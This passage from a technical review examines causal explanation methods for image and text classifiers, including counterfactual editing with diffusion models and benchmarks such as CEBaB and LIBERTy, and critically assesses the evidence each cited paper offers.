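Alipour and colleagues applied this to a classifier of "attractive" faces, using 200 generated images and six attributes. Adding heavy makeup or youth was most often sufficient to change "unattractive" to "attractive". Among faces classified as attractive, adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to remove the label. The paper reports the scores only as bar charts. As a check, they also explained a simple logistic regression with known weights, and the attributes with large weights generally received high scores.

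The method assumes that the six attributes are independent, but the shift predictor often changes other attributes along with the requested one. Alipour and colleagues regard this as a sign of realism. But if adding makeup also makes a face look younger, the score for makeup is neither a direct effect, because youth also changed, nor a total effect, because makeup doesn't cause youth. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not separate the attributes' effects well, and they propose learning a structural causal model to fix this.

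Even with a correct causal model, explanations based on these probabilities can identify the wrong feature as the cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores only of men. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her, so the total effect of gender in her case is 0, even though the bank never checked her credit.

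The theory of actual causality gives the right answer here by also holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her gender caused the refusal. In Pearl's terms, gender has a natural direct effect even though its total effect is 0. Urbaniak and colleagues turn this idea into a graded score by averaging over many choices of which facts to hold fixed. When they held nothing fixed, their score wrongly ranked Alice's credit above her gender.

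### Thick strokes and bright strokes

In *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) used Morpho-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with adjustable thickness, slant and intensity (the brightness of the stroke). Its causal graph is known because programmers wrote it. In the version the researchers used, thickness causes intensity. They trained a variational autoencoder and a BiGAN, another type of generator, to redraw a digit in the same handwriting with different attributes.

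They then changed one attribute at a time and looked for the smallest set of pixels that was enough for the classifier to keep its answer. Brighter digits needed fewer pixels, and so did thicker ones. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues suggest that the effect of thickness is probably indirect, through intensity, because thickening a stroke also brightens it. They do not report thickening the stroke while holding intensity fixed, which would have tested this idea.

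The ranking of attributes comes from applying SHAP to a classifier that takes attributes instead of images as input. For a given thickness, slant, intensity and digit, its output is the image classifier's average output over four generated images with those attributes. Slant and thickness had the most influence, and intensity had less. The two generators gave broadly the same ranking but different sizes of influence. Ordinary SHAP does not use the causal graph, so it would not attribute to thickness the effect that thickness has by changing intensity.

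Taylor-Melanson and colleagues also searched for altered digits that the classifier would assign to a chosen class. They scored each result by dividing the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the original class, so a value below 1 means the picture looks more like the target. Their gradient-based search averaged about 0.65 with either generator, compared with 2.89 and 1.54 for two methods from an existing software package. Their version that needs only the classifier's outputs averaged 1.11 and 1.24. The scores measure how recognisable the pictures are, and the search varied only the digit label, so the comparison does not show whether knowing that thickness causes intensity improves an explanation.

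### Making a face old

Bjøru and colleagues use a causal graph when they edit photographs. Their framework combines a structural causal model of the concepts, a generator that draws a face with given concepts, and the classifier. In the model for their age classifier, age affects grey hair and glasses. The intervention do(young = 0) therefore makes the face itself older and also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. The framework generates a picture for each combination of hair and glasses, runs the classifier on each picture, and weights the results by the probability of each combination.

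The classifier labelled one woman "young". Ageing her face alone did not change the label, but adding grey hair, glasses or both to the aged face did. The probability that do(young = 0) would change her label was 0.121 under the causal model and 0 if the concepts were treated as independent.

Across the test photographs, the graph made much less difference. The same intervention changed "young" to "old" with probability 0.972 under the causal model and 0.966 under independence, so for most faces the aged features alone were enough to change the label. Grey hair alone changed it with probability 0.318 (0.580 for men and 0.181 for women), although Bjøru and colleagues note that the edited grey hair looked poor and that this may have affected the result.

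In the second model, which is for the classifier of attractive faces, makeup affects whether a person appears to have a pointy nose or arched eyebrows. For young women without makeup whom the classifier labelled unattractive, adding makeup changed the label with probability 0.410 under the causal model and 0.353 when the concepts were assumed to be independent.

Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because direct effects depend on which concepts the user has named. If "young" is the only concept, its whole effect on the image is direct. If the list includes every visible feature that age changes, the direct effect is 0. The total effect is the same in both cases. This is a good argument against reporting a direct effect without saying what stayed fixed. But estimating the total effect requires a causal model of people as well as access to the classifier.

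Even the right graph and unlimited data may not determine a counterfactual probability. For example, the classifier that uses only hair might output "old" when the score is above 0.5. The probability that a young person without grey hair would have been labelled "old" if they had been old then depends on what we assume about ageing and grey hair. Both of the following assumptions fit the data. If ageing never removes grey hair, 60% of people would be grey only when old, and the probability is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If the 10% who are grey when young would not be grey when old, the probability is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78.

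Bjøru and colleagues therefore also calculate the range of answers that fit the graph and the data. The range for the woman's photograph was 0.121 to 0.138. They obtained a single answer by ruling out implausible cases, such as people who have grey hair only when young. Their ranges were narrow. But they warn that for rare cases a range can run from 0 to 1, so two models that fit the data equally well could give opposite explanations of the same classifier, each with certainty.

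### Reversing an arrow

The direction of the arrows matters even more. Suppose someone draws the arrow between age and hair the wrong way round. In the reversed model, 40% of people have grey hair. A person with grey hair is old with probability 0.875, and a person without it is old with probability 0.25. The reversed model gives the same data as the original. For example, the share of old, grey-haired people is 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.35 in the reversed model and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in the original.

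Under the reversed model, making people old does not change their hair. The average score is 0.48 under both do(old) and do(young), so the total effect of age is 0.

| | Age causes grey hair | Grey hair causes age |
|---|---|---|
| People who are old and grey | 35% | 35% |
| Score for grey hair / other hair | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.2 |
| Direct effect of age | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of age | 0.42 | 0 |
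| Causal Shapley credit of age | 0.105 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley credit of hair | 0.315 | 0.42 |
| Asymmetric credit of age | 0.21 | 0 |

Both columns use the same classifier and data, but only the direct effect stays the same whichever way the causal arrow points. The direction is clear for age and grey hair, because dyeing someone's hair grey does not age them, but it is harder to determine for other pairs. Heskes and colleagues mention obesity and sleep apnoea, which may cause each other or share a genetic cause. For a model that uses only sleep apnoea, obesity gets half of the credit for the indirect effect if the two cause each other, and none if they only share a cause.

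Users therefore have to supply information that neither the classifier nor the data contains. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) requires users to specify a partial causal order of the features and whether hidden common causes affect each group. The method in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) requires the full causal graph. The paper shows that, if the graph is correct, a single trained causal model can answer every interventional question that the graph and the data determine. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that causal graphs need variables with a fixed meaning, which the pixels of an image do not have.

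Bjøru and colleagues learned most of their graph from the data and used a large language model to choose the direction of the arrows. The graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, but they concede that this link might reflect how the photographs were selected rather than a causal effect. They also made age and gender independent because they judged the correlation between them in the photographs to be spurious. These decisions are reasonable, but different ones would probably change the numbers.

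*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) graphs how a language model gets from a text to a classification, instead of modelling the world. The same model generates the concepts, such as "sensitivity to light" for a classifier of headaches, and identifies which diagnoses each concept supports in a given text. It also rewrites texts, changing one concept at a time, to provide varied data for the algorithm that infers the graph's arrows.

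An arrow between two concepts in this graph is a claim about the language model, so facts about patients cannot refute it. But Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no known graph to compare theirs with, so they tested whether their graphs were stable and predicted the model's answers. They also required every effect of the text on the classification to pass through the named concepts. If the model uses something it does not name, the graph will leave it out or attribute its effect to another concept.

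## How do diffusion models and image editors intervene on photographs?

A causal graph can show which attributes should change together, but it does not produce the changed photograph. Early estimates of concept effects used small autoencoders, whose blurry images were adequate for digits and coloured bars but not for street scenes. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps.

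### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts by mixing an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, α_t falls from 1 to about 0, so x_t goes from the photograph to pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise ε from x_t. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image. Repeating this in small steps, starting from pure noise, produces a new picture.

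Editing an existing photograph takes three steps:

1. Replace part of the photograph with noise. One way is to add random noise up to an intermediate level, which destroys fine detail but keeps the layout. Another is inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards to find a noise pattern that would rebuild roughly the same photograph.
2. Choose a target, such as a class, a list of attributes or a phrase.
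3. Remove the noise step by step, pushing the image towards the target each time. This push is called guidance.

The classifier under study can guide the edit, which is then a search for any realistic change that flips the classifier's output. If a named concept guides the edit instead, the editor doesn't use the classifier, and the experimenter runs the classifier on the finished picture.

Only an edit guided by a named concept estimates the effect of a factor chosen beforehand. Suppose the classifier that uses only shape is given a red, round object. A search for an edit that flips the output would make the object square, and might also make it green, because most square objects in the data are green. The search continues until the output changes, so the change doesn't show whether colour matters. If an image editor is asked for the same object in green, the output stays at 1, which correctly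 gives colour an effect of 0.

### Searching for a change that flips the output

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, 2024) introduces LDCE, a search method that works on a compressed code of the image instead of the pixels. It can use a general-purpose diffusion model that was not trained on the classifier's data. LDCE adds noise to the code and then removes it in steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, runs the classifier on that estimate and follows the gradient towards the target class, with a penalty for moving away from the original. It therefore needs the classifier's gradients as well as its outputs.

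Following the classifier's gradient alone gave blurry, unrealistic pictures. LDCE therefore compares that gradient at each location with the direction the diffusion model would move to draw the target class. Where the angle between them is too large, LDCE sets the gradient to zero.

Schrodi and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the filter improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but cut the share of flipped outputs from 98.4% to 83.1%. With a text-guided model, it improved FID from 38.0 to 21.0 but cut the share of flipped outputs from 98.5% to 84.4%.

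The lost flips matter because the filter removes changes that the classifier responds to but the diffusion model does not associate with the class, and an auditor may be looking for those changes. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, but they point out that it doesn't add features of its own. An earlier method, DVCE, used a second classifier to keep its edits meaningful. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the classifier under study and kept only the second one, the edited pictures looked much the same, so DVCE's pictures mainly explained the second classifier.

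LDCE's edits suggested reasons for several of ResNet-50's mistakes. To change a prediction from "kite" to the correct "bald eagle", the search whitened the bird's head and tail. Young bald eagles lack these white feathers. Schrodi and colleagues then collected new pictures with the suspected characteristics, and the network misclassified 88% of the young bald eagles, 74% of the painted wooden spoons and 48% of the closed-toe sandals. This confirms that such pictures are hard for the network, but it does not establish that the missing white head is the reason, because young eagles differ from adults in other ways too.

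For a classifier of young and old faces, searches that made faces "old" tended to add glasses, which suggested that glasses affected the classifier's output. To estimate that effect, InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, was used to add glasses to photographs of 50 young people and remove them from photographs of 50 old people. Adding glasses moved the output by 7.6% towards "old", and removing them moved it by 8.7% towards "young".

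Newer search methods mostly aim to make edits faster and more local. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to find the regions that matter and restricts changes to them. *FiRe* (2026) refines the picture at one fixed noise level, and reports that a MaskDiME mask still left scattered changes when the task was to add a smile. A local edit is easier to read, but it can still combine several properties. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), one edit by an earlier type of method changed hair colour, gender and makeup together. The paper attributes this to moving straight across the classifier's decision boundary, which mixes correlated attributes if the classifier relies on a misleading cue.

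### Ranking attributes described in words

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, in *Explaining in Diffusion*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, start from a list of attributes instead. Their method, DiffEx, works as follows:

1. Show a few images to a model that handles both pictures and text, here GPT-4, and ask for a hierarchy of attributes, such as facial hair, then beard, then goatee.
2. Use a text-guided diffusion editor to give each attribute to a set of sample images.
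3. Run the classifier and compute the attribute's influence.
4. Keep the most influential attributes, try their subtypes and combinations, and retain those that score higher than the attribute they came from.

With g(x_i, s) for image i edited to show attribute s, and C for the classifier's score for the chosen class, the influence is

I(s) = | (1/N) Σ C(g(x_i, s)) − (1/N) Σ C(x_i) |

This measure resembles the causal concept effect, except that it drops the sign and compares edited images with unedited ones. It therefore counts the effect of any blur or artefact from the editor as part of the attribute's influence.

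Kazimi and colleagues applied DiffEx to classifiers of faces, birds, wild cats, pets, leaves, retinal scans, food, clothes and places. Their preprint, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), lists the ten highest-scoring attributes for four of these domains. The table gives the first, second and tenth attributes for each of the four.

| Domain | Highest influence | Tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | eyebrows 0.74, makeup 0.50 | hair 0.10 |
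| Birds | upperparts colour 0.55, head colour 0.55 | feather texture 0.04 |
| Leaves | base colour 0.97, vein colour 0.91 | orientation 0.03 |
| Retinal scans | glaucoma 0.43, subretinal haemorrhage 0.42 | cataract 0.04 |

With the same method, adding a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs much more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in its training photographs. A collar is easy to recognise in the edited picture, but glaucoma is a diagnosis, and a general-purpose editor prompted with "glaucoma" will draw whatever it associates with the word. The score of 0.43 measures the effect of that drawing, which only an eye specialist could compare with the disease.

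In one study, 35 participants tried to pick the attribute that best explained an edited picture of a bird. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx (an earlier method that trains a generator for each classifier), and 53% with Grad-CAM heat maps. But participants saw the name of the attribute next to each DiffEx picture and not next to the StylEx pictures, so the result is weak evidence about which method describes the classifier better.

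In another study, fifty participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether an edit had changed only the requested attribute. The average rating was 3.20 for faces and 3.16 for birds, close to the middle of the scale. Kazimi and colleagues conclude that the edits kept unrelated changes small, but concede that entangled edits could confound the classifier's scores.

### Removing objects

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, remove concepts instead of adding them, and need only the classifier's outputs. For each photograph, a multimodal language model proposes concepts, such as "beak" and "feathers". A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines each one. An inpainting network called LaMa, which is not a diffusion model, fills the outlined region with plausible background. The concept's score is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence:

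s(x, k) = f(x) − f(x without k)

Here f is the classifier's score for the class it assigned to the original photograph. OCCAM stores the scores for all images in a knowledge graph, and a language model queries the graph to write a report on each class.

The main test used three classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) and 15,380 images from Broden, a collection with outlined objects, parts and materials. Removing a concept lowered confidence by 47% to 52% on average, and removing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 94% to 96%. The corresponding drops for CE-FAM, a method that reads concepts from a network's activations, were 44% to 49% and 84% to 88%.

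Russo and colleagues treat a larger fall as better evidence of a cause, but removing a larger region will usually produce a larger fall. These averages do not adjust for size, and the test excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the image. According to the sample report on a class of parrots, the classifier relies on "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage", whose removal caused very large falls, and much less on the beak and eye. But erasing the macaw also erases its beak and eye, so the report compares removing a whole bird with removing small parts of one.

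Another experiment did adjust for size when ranking concepts. It used five classifiers that match images with text, and removed each one's three most influential concepts in turn, starting with the weakest of the three. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 69% to 23%, then 11%, then 7%. SigLIP's fell from 78% to 29%, then 17%, then 14%. Russo and colleagues interpret SigLIP's results as reliance on more widely spread evidence. The table has no row for removing random regions of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to these concepts.

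To rule out inpainting artefacts, they report an FID of 0.76 between the original and edited Broden images and conclude that the falls in confidence are genuine causal effects. This conclusion is too strong, because FID compares whole collections of images and most of each edited picture is identical to the original. A low value is to be expected even if the filled regions contain artefacts, and the classifier might respond to those artefacts.

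### One guidance strength for all attributes

Text-guided and label-guided editors often change more than the user asked for. For example, an edit to hair colour can also alter a person's apparent age or gender (Tan, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026, *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing*). As with the earlier generators, one cause is correlations in the training data. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, identified another cause in the guidance itself.

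Their editor inverts a photograph, changes one attribute in a list c and denoises under the new list. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the list and once without it. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε(no list) + ω · [ε(c) − ε(no list)]

The weight ω is 1 for ordinary generation, and users raise it when the requested change is too faint. A weight of ω favours images in proportion to p(x) · p(c | x)^ω. But c lists every attribute, including the ones that should stay the same. To make a young man smile, c is "smiling, male, young", and a high ω strengthens all three. If one candidate picture looks male with probability 0.9 and another with 0.6, the first is favoured by a factor of 1.5 at ω = 1 and about 3.4 at ω = 3.

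Xia and colleagues therefore divide the list into the attributes that the intervention should affect, including any that the changed attribute causes, and the attributes that should not change. Each group gets its own weight:

ε_guided = ε(no list) + ω_aff · [ε(c_aff) − ε(no list)] + ω_inv · [ε(c_inv) − ε(no list)]

The formula assumes the two groups are independent given the noisy image. It does not require retraining with a new objective, but each denoising step takes three network evaluations instead of two.

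The test used 1,000 photographs of faces, each 64 pixels wide. A separate network measured how recognisable each attribute was in the edited pictures, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows the results when the requested change was to the smile. The last column gives the average pixel error between the original photograph and the picture produced by reversing the edit.

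| Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| ω = 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| ω_aff = 3, ω_inv = 1.2 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |

With a single weight of 3, the smile became clearer, but young faces also became more recognisably young and old faces more recognisably old. Using these edits to measure the effect of smiling on an age classifier would give the wrong answer for individual faces. The errors might cancel in a collection with equal numbers of young and old people, but not if most were young. Separate weights gave an even clearer smile and nearly removed the effect on age.

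The gain was similar for chest X-rays. When the edit changed the patient's sex, a single weight of 3 raised recognition of the other attributes by 10.7 points on average. Separate weights raised it by 0.6 points and had about the same effect on sex. Auxiliary networks had adjusted the autoencoder of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues to make the requested change visible. This autoencoder raised recognition of the other attributes by 9.0 points, so the adjustment has a similar side effect.

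Separate weights can also overcorrect. When the edit changed age, a single weight of 3 raised recognition of sex from 95.7 to 99.9. An age weight of 3 and a second weight of 1.2 lowered it to 90.0, which is further from the original 95.7. With an age weight of 2, it was 94.5. Xia and colleagues count lower values as better when comparing their method with others, but making a face's sex harder to recognise is also an unrequested change. They chose the weights by trial, and their method also needs labelled attributes and a causal graph. For the faces, they assumed that age, sex and smiling do not affect one another.

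### How researchers detect side effects

Attribute predictors, such as the network used for the table, measure only attributes chosen in advance, so they can miss other side effects. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, strong guidance towards a smile also added glasses. A person looking at the picture could see the glasses, but the scores didn't reflect them because the predictors covered only smiling, sex and age. Predictors also make mistakes. The age predictor scored only 83 on real photographs, and if it had learned to associate smiles with youth, its output would change when the editor added a smile, even if the edit didn't change the person's age.

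An experimenter can test reversibility without a list of attributes by making an edit, undoing it with the opposite edit and comparing the result with the original photograph. This detects loss of the person's identity and damage that accumulates across edits. It would miss an editor that always added glasses when it added a smile and removed them when it removed the smile. An editor that changed nothing would also get a perfect score.

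Minimality checks measure how much of the picture changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses recent text-guided editors, FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and verifies each edit automatically. A detector and a segmentation model outline the object that should change. The check aligns the original and edited pictures to discount small shifts, then requires enough changed pixels inside the outline and few outside. This works for objects such as a hat or a cup, but an attribute such as age has no outline. The check also misses side effects inside the outline, and it could penalise an editor for correctly removing a car's shadow along with the car, because the shadow falls outside the car's outline.

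Masks that prevent side effects have a similar limit, because they control where the picture changes but not what the model draws there. Tan and colleagues, for example, learn a causal graph from the attribute labels of CelebA and let the diffusion model redraw only regions that belong to direct causes of the target attribute.

Researchers disagree on whether a smaller change is better. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* calls for small changes that are not too subtle, ideally to a single concept. Schrodi and colleagues counted lower values of a similarity score as better, although its inventors had counted higher values as better, because they found that methods with higher similarity tended to flip fewer outputs. The smallest change that flips a classifier's output is often an adversarial pattern, a slight disturbance of many pixels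 that a person cannot see. Such a pattern would score very well on minimality but would not show which visible property matters.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* warns that its six standard quality measures cannot detect such a meaningless pattern if it also fools the networks that compute the measures. As a further test, it adds the edited pictures to a classifier's training data and checks whether accuracy improves, since a meaningless pattern would not improve it. In a similar earlier test, Kazimi and colleagues added 100 edited faces with a fringe or makeup to an age classifier's training data, and its accuracy on people with a fringe rose from 68% to 96%. This is good evidence that the edits contained realistic fringes, but an edit that changed the fringe and the hair colour together could have helped just as much.

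## How can an explanation be checked against known effects?

An explanation of a program is faithful only if it describes how the program actually reaches its outputs. Checks on an edited photograph can show that it looks realistic and that other attributes stayed the same, but not that an explanation built on such edits is correct. People also can't judge whether an explanation is correct by how convincing it sounds. Suppose an explanation of a program that ranks job applicants gives work experience as the main factor and gender as almost irrelevant. This is plausible because a sensible recruiter would choose that way, but the program might still rely on gender.

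Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, warn against the related mistake of assuming that a model uses everything it encodes. A network's activations may encode an applicant's gender without that information affecting the ranking.

Researchers often tested explanation methods by checking whether the methods agreed with one another, but two methods can agree because both follow the same misleading correlation. A better test compares each explanation with a reference effect, the measured change in the classifier's output when someone changes the concept in the input. The coloured bars and pasted objects provided such references for images. For text, someone has to write a second version of each document with the concept changed.

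### Restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the requested change.

For a review x and its rewritten version x′, the individual causal concept effect on a classifier f is

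f(x′) − f(x)

The classifier f gives a probability for each star rating from one to five, so the effect of a change to a review is a list of five numbers. Averaging these effects over many reviews estimates the causal concept effect. For BERT, a language model trained here to predict the rating, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. Changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75 stars.

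An explanation method has to predict these effects without seeing the rewritten review. Abraham and colleagues compared six methods, including TCAV and the conditional difference, with a simple baseline called matching. To estimate the effect of better service on a review that praises the food and criticises the waiter, matching looks for another real review that praises both. It then runs the classifier on both reviews and subtracts one output from the other. The two reviews may differ in restaurant, length and style. Even so, matching did best overall, and only two of the six methods equalled or beat it on any measure of error.

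The comparison was somewhat uneven because matching used the requested value of the concept and predicted labels for the other concepts, while TCAV used neither. TCAV therefore gave the same result whether the edited text described better service or no longer mentioned service at all.

Gat and colleagues later had ChatGPT rewrite the reviews. Its rewrites had an average error of 0.30 to 0.32 across five classifiers, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for randomly chosen matches. Rewriting by a language model therefore seemed the best way to explain a text classifier. However, the comparison may have favored ChatGPT, because people rewrote the reviews to make the reference texts, and they may edit a short review much as ChatGPT does.

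### A causal model that writes documents

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human writers with an explicit structural causal model. It produces each pair of texts as follows:

1. Draw random noise and compute the value of every concept from the model's equations.
2. Choose a persona, such as facts about the writer's job and hobbies, and a template that sets the structure of the text.
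3. Give the concepts, persona and template to the language model GPT-4o, which writes the text. Its temperature is zero, so it picks the likeliest next word each time instead of drawing one at random.
4. Change one concept and recompute the concepts that depend on it, using the same noise. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.

These are Pearl's steps for a counterfactual, except that nobody has to infer the noise because the program recorded it.

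One of the three datasets contains personal statements from job applicants. Its equations include:

- education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise
- work experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise
- quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + work experience) + noise

The program codes each concept as a number and rounds each result to an available level. For example, a white woman (race 2, gender 0) might be in the youngest age group (0) and have no volunteering or certificates. If the noise is 0.35 for education and 0 elsewhere, her education is 1.15, which rounds to 1 (a bachelor's degree). Her work experience is then 0 (two to five years), and her quality is 0 ("not recommended").

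Changing her gender to male (1) raises education to 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Work experience rises to level 1, or six to ten years, and quality to 1, "potential hire". The second statement therefore describes a man with a higher degree and more experience. The reference effect of gender is a total effect because it is the classifier's response to all of these changes.

The second dataset consists of interviews with nurses, and the classifier predicts whether a nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. The third consists of forum posts in which patients describe their symptoms, and the classifier predicts whether they have migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Because the disease causes the symptoms, changing a symptom doesn't change the true disease but may change the classifier's output. The texts average 311 to 351 words, and each dataset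 has roughly 900 to 1,300 test pairs.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Toker and colleagues score explanations in two ways. One, error distance, treats the estimated and reference effects as vectors and averages three differences between them, with 0 as a perfect score: the straight-line distance, the difference in length, and the cosine distance, which compares only direction.

Order-faithfulness measures whether an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. For each class, it subtracts the second effect from the first, once for the reference and once for the explanation. The score is the share of classes for which the two differences have the same sign.

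For example, suppose an applicant gains a master's degree in one version of a statement and a certificate in another.

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect of degree | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Reference effect of certificate | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Reference difference | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Estimated effect of degree | −0.60 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
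| Estimated effect of certificate | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Estimated difference | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The signs agree for the first and third classes, so order-faithfulness is 2/3. The error distance for the degree is 0.25, nearly all of it because the estimate is about twice the true effect. Halving every estimate would reduce that error but leave order-faithfulness unchanged. Order-faithfulness therefore suits methods that report importance on an arbitrary scale, but it penalises a mistake over a tiny gap as much as one over a large gap.

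### Matching did better than rewriting

The test covered five classifiers. DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 are fairly small language models that Toker and colleagues trained on each task, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o received only instructions. The first six numeric columns of the table show error distances, averaged over the three datasets.

| Explanation method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen | Llama | GPT-4o | Average error | Order-faithfulness |
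|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, concept labels | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence network | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
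| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (diseases only) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.87 | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods differ in how they measure the similarity of two texts. The most accurate one trains a DeBERTa network to predict the task's label, then compares texts by that network's internal representations. Concept erasure removes information about a concept from the explained model's activations, so that a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept in them.

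Toker and colleagues suggest that the network learns which similarities matter by training on the task. A network trained to judge applicants can ignore differences in wording and focus on education. But the explanation error was by far the lowest when the explained classifier was also a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. The method beat matching on concept probabilities by 0.18 for DeBERTa but by only 0.04 for GPT-4o. Much of its success may therefore come from using a close copy of the classifier.

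This kind of matching can also fail when a network trained to predict quality places two applicants close together because it predicts the same quality for both. If the method then matches them, the estimated effect will be close to 0 even when the concept matters. This might explain why a similar method did no better than random matching on the restaurant reviews, where Gat and colleagues trained the network to predict the star rating.

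Even the best method got about a quarter of the order comparisons wrong. It did somewhat better at ranking concepts by their average effect over a whole dataset, with 78% to 88% of pairs in the right order. ConceptSHAP, a Shapley method for concepts, ordered only 33% to 45% of pairs correctly. But the best method still made an important mistake on GPT-4o's judgments of applicants. The three most influential concepts were work experience, education and race, but the method listed age instead of race, so an auditor looking for racial bias could have missed it.

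Rewriting performed much worse than on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that Gemini makes the small edits a person would make, without knowing how the causal model would change the other concepts. Matching has an advantage here because its candidates come from that causal model. But this cannot be the whole reason, because rewriting had its largest error, 0.67, on the disease posts, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom.

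The choice of prompt does not explain the result either. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that lists which concepts must stay fixed and which may change, and called it the best of four. But in their own figures for three classifiers of job applicants, another prompt had a lower error (0.54 instead of 0.57). Even with that prompt, rewriting would have done worse than every matching method on those classifiers.

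### Responses to race, gender and age

The same pairs of texts can measure how strongly a classifier responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so the largest possible score is 2. The "true effect" in the table is the effect on the label in the causal model.

| | Applicants: race | Applicants: gender | Applicants: age | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: age |
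|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| True effect | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

Llama and GPT-4o mostly responded less than the models trained on the task. Toker and colleagues attribute this to later training that discourages language models from relying on demographic traits. The evidence for that explanation is weak. Llama responded just as little to a nurse's department (0.23), although department strongly affects violence in the causal model, and GPT-4o responded to the nurses' race more than any other model did. Neither model had seen the training data, so neither had much chance to learn effects the designers had invented. Comparing the same model before and after the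 later training would be a better test.

These scores also measure total effects, so GPT-4o's score of 0.21 for applicants' gender may partly or entirely be a response to education.

### When do approximate counterfactuals preserve the order?

Gat and colleagues proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly if the classifier's average output for the approximate texts equals its average output under the real intervention. They also proved that a method based only on observed data can rank them incorrectly. Their proof adds a hidden common cause that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the observed texts unchanged. The method therefore gives the same ranking with and without the hidden cause, and must be wrong in one of the two cases.

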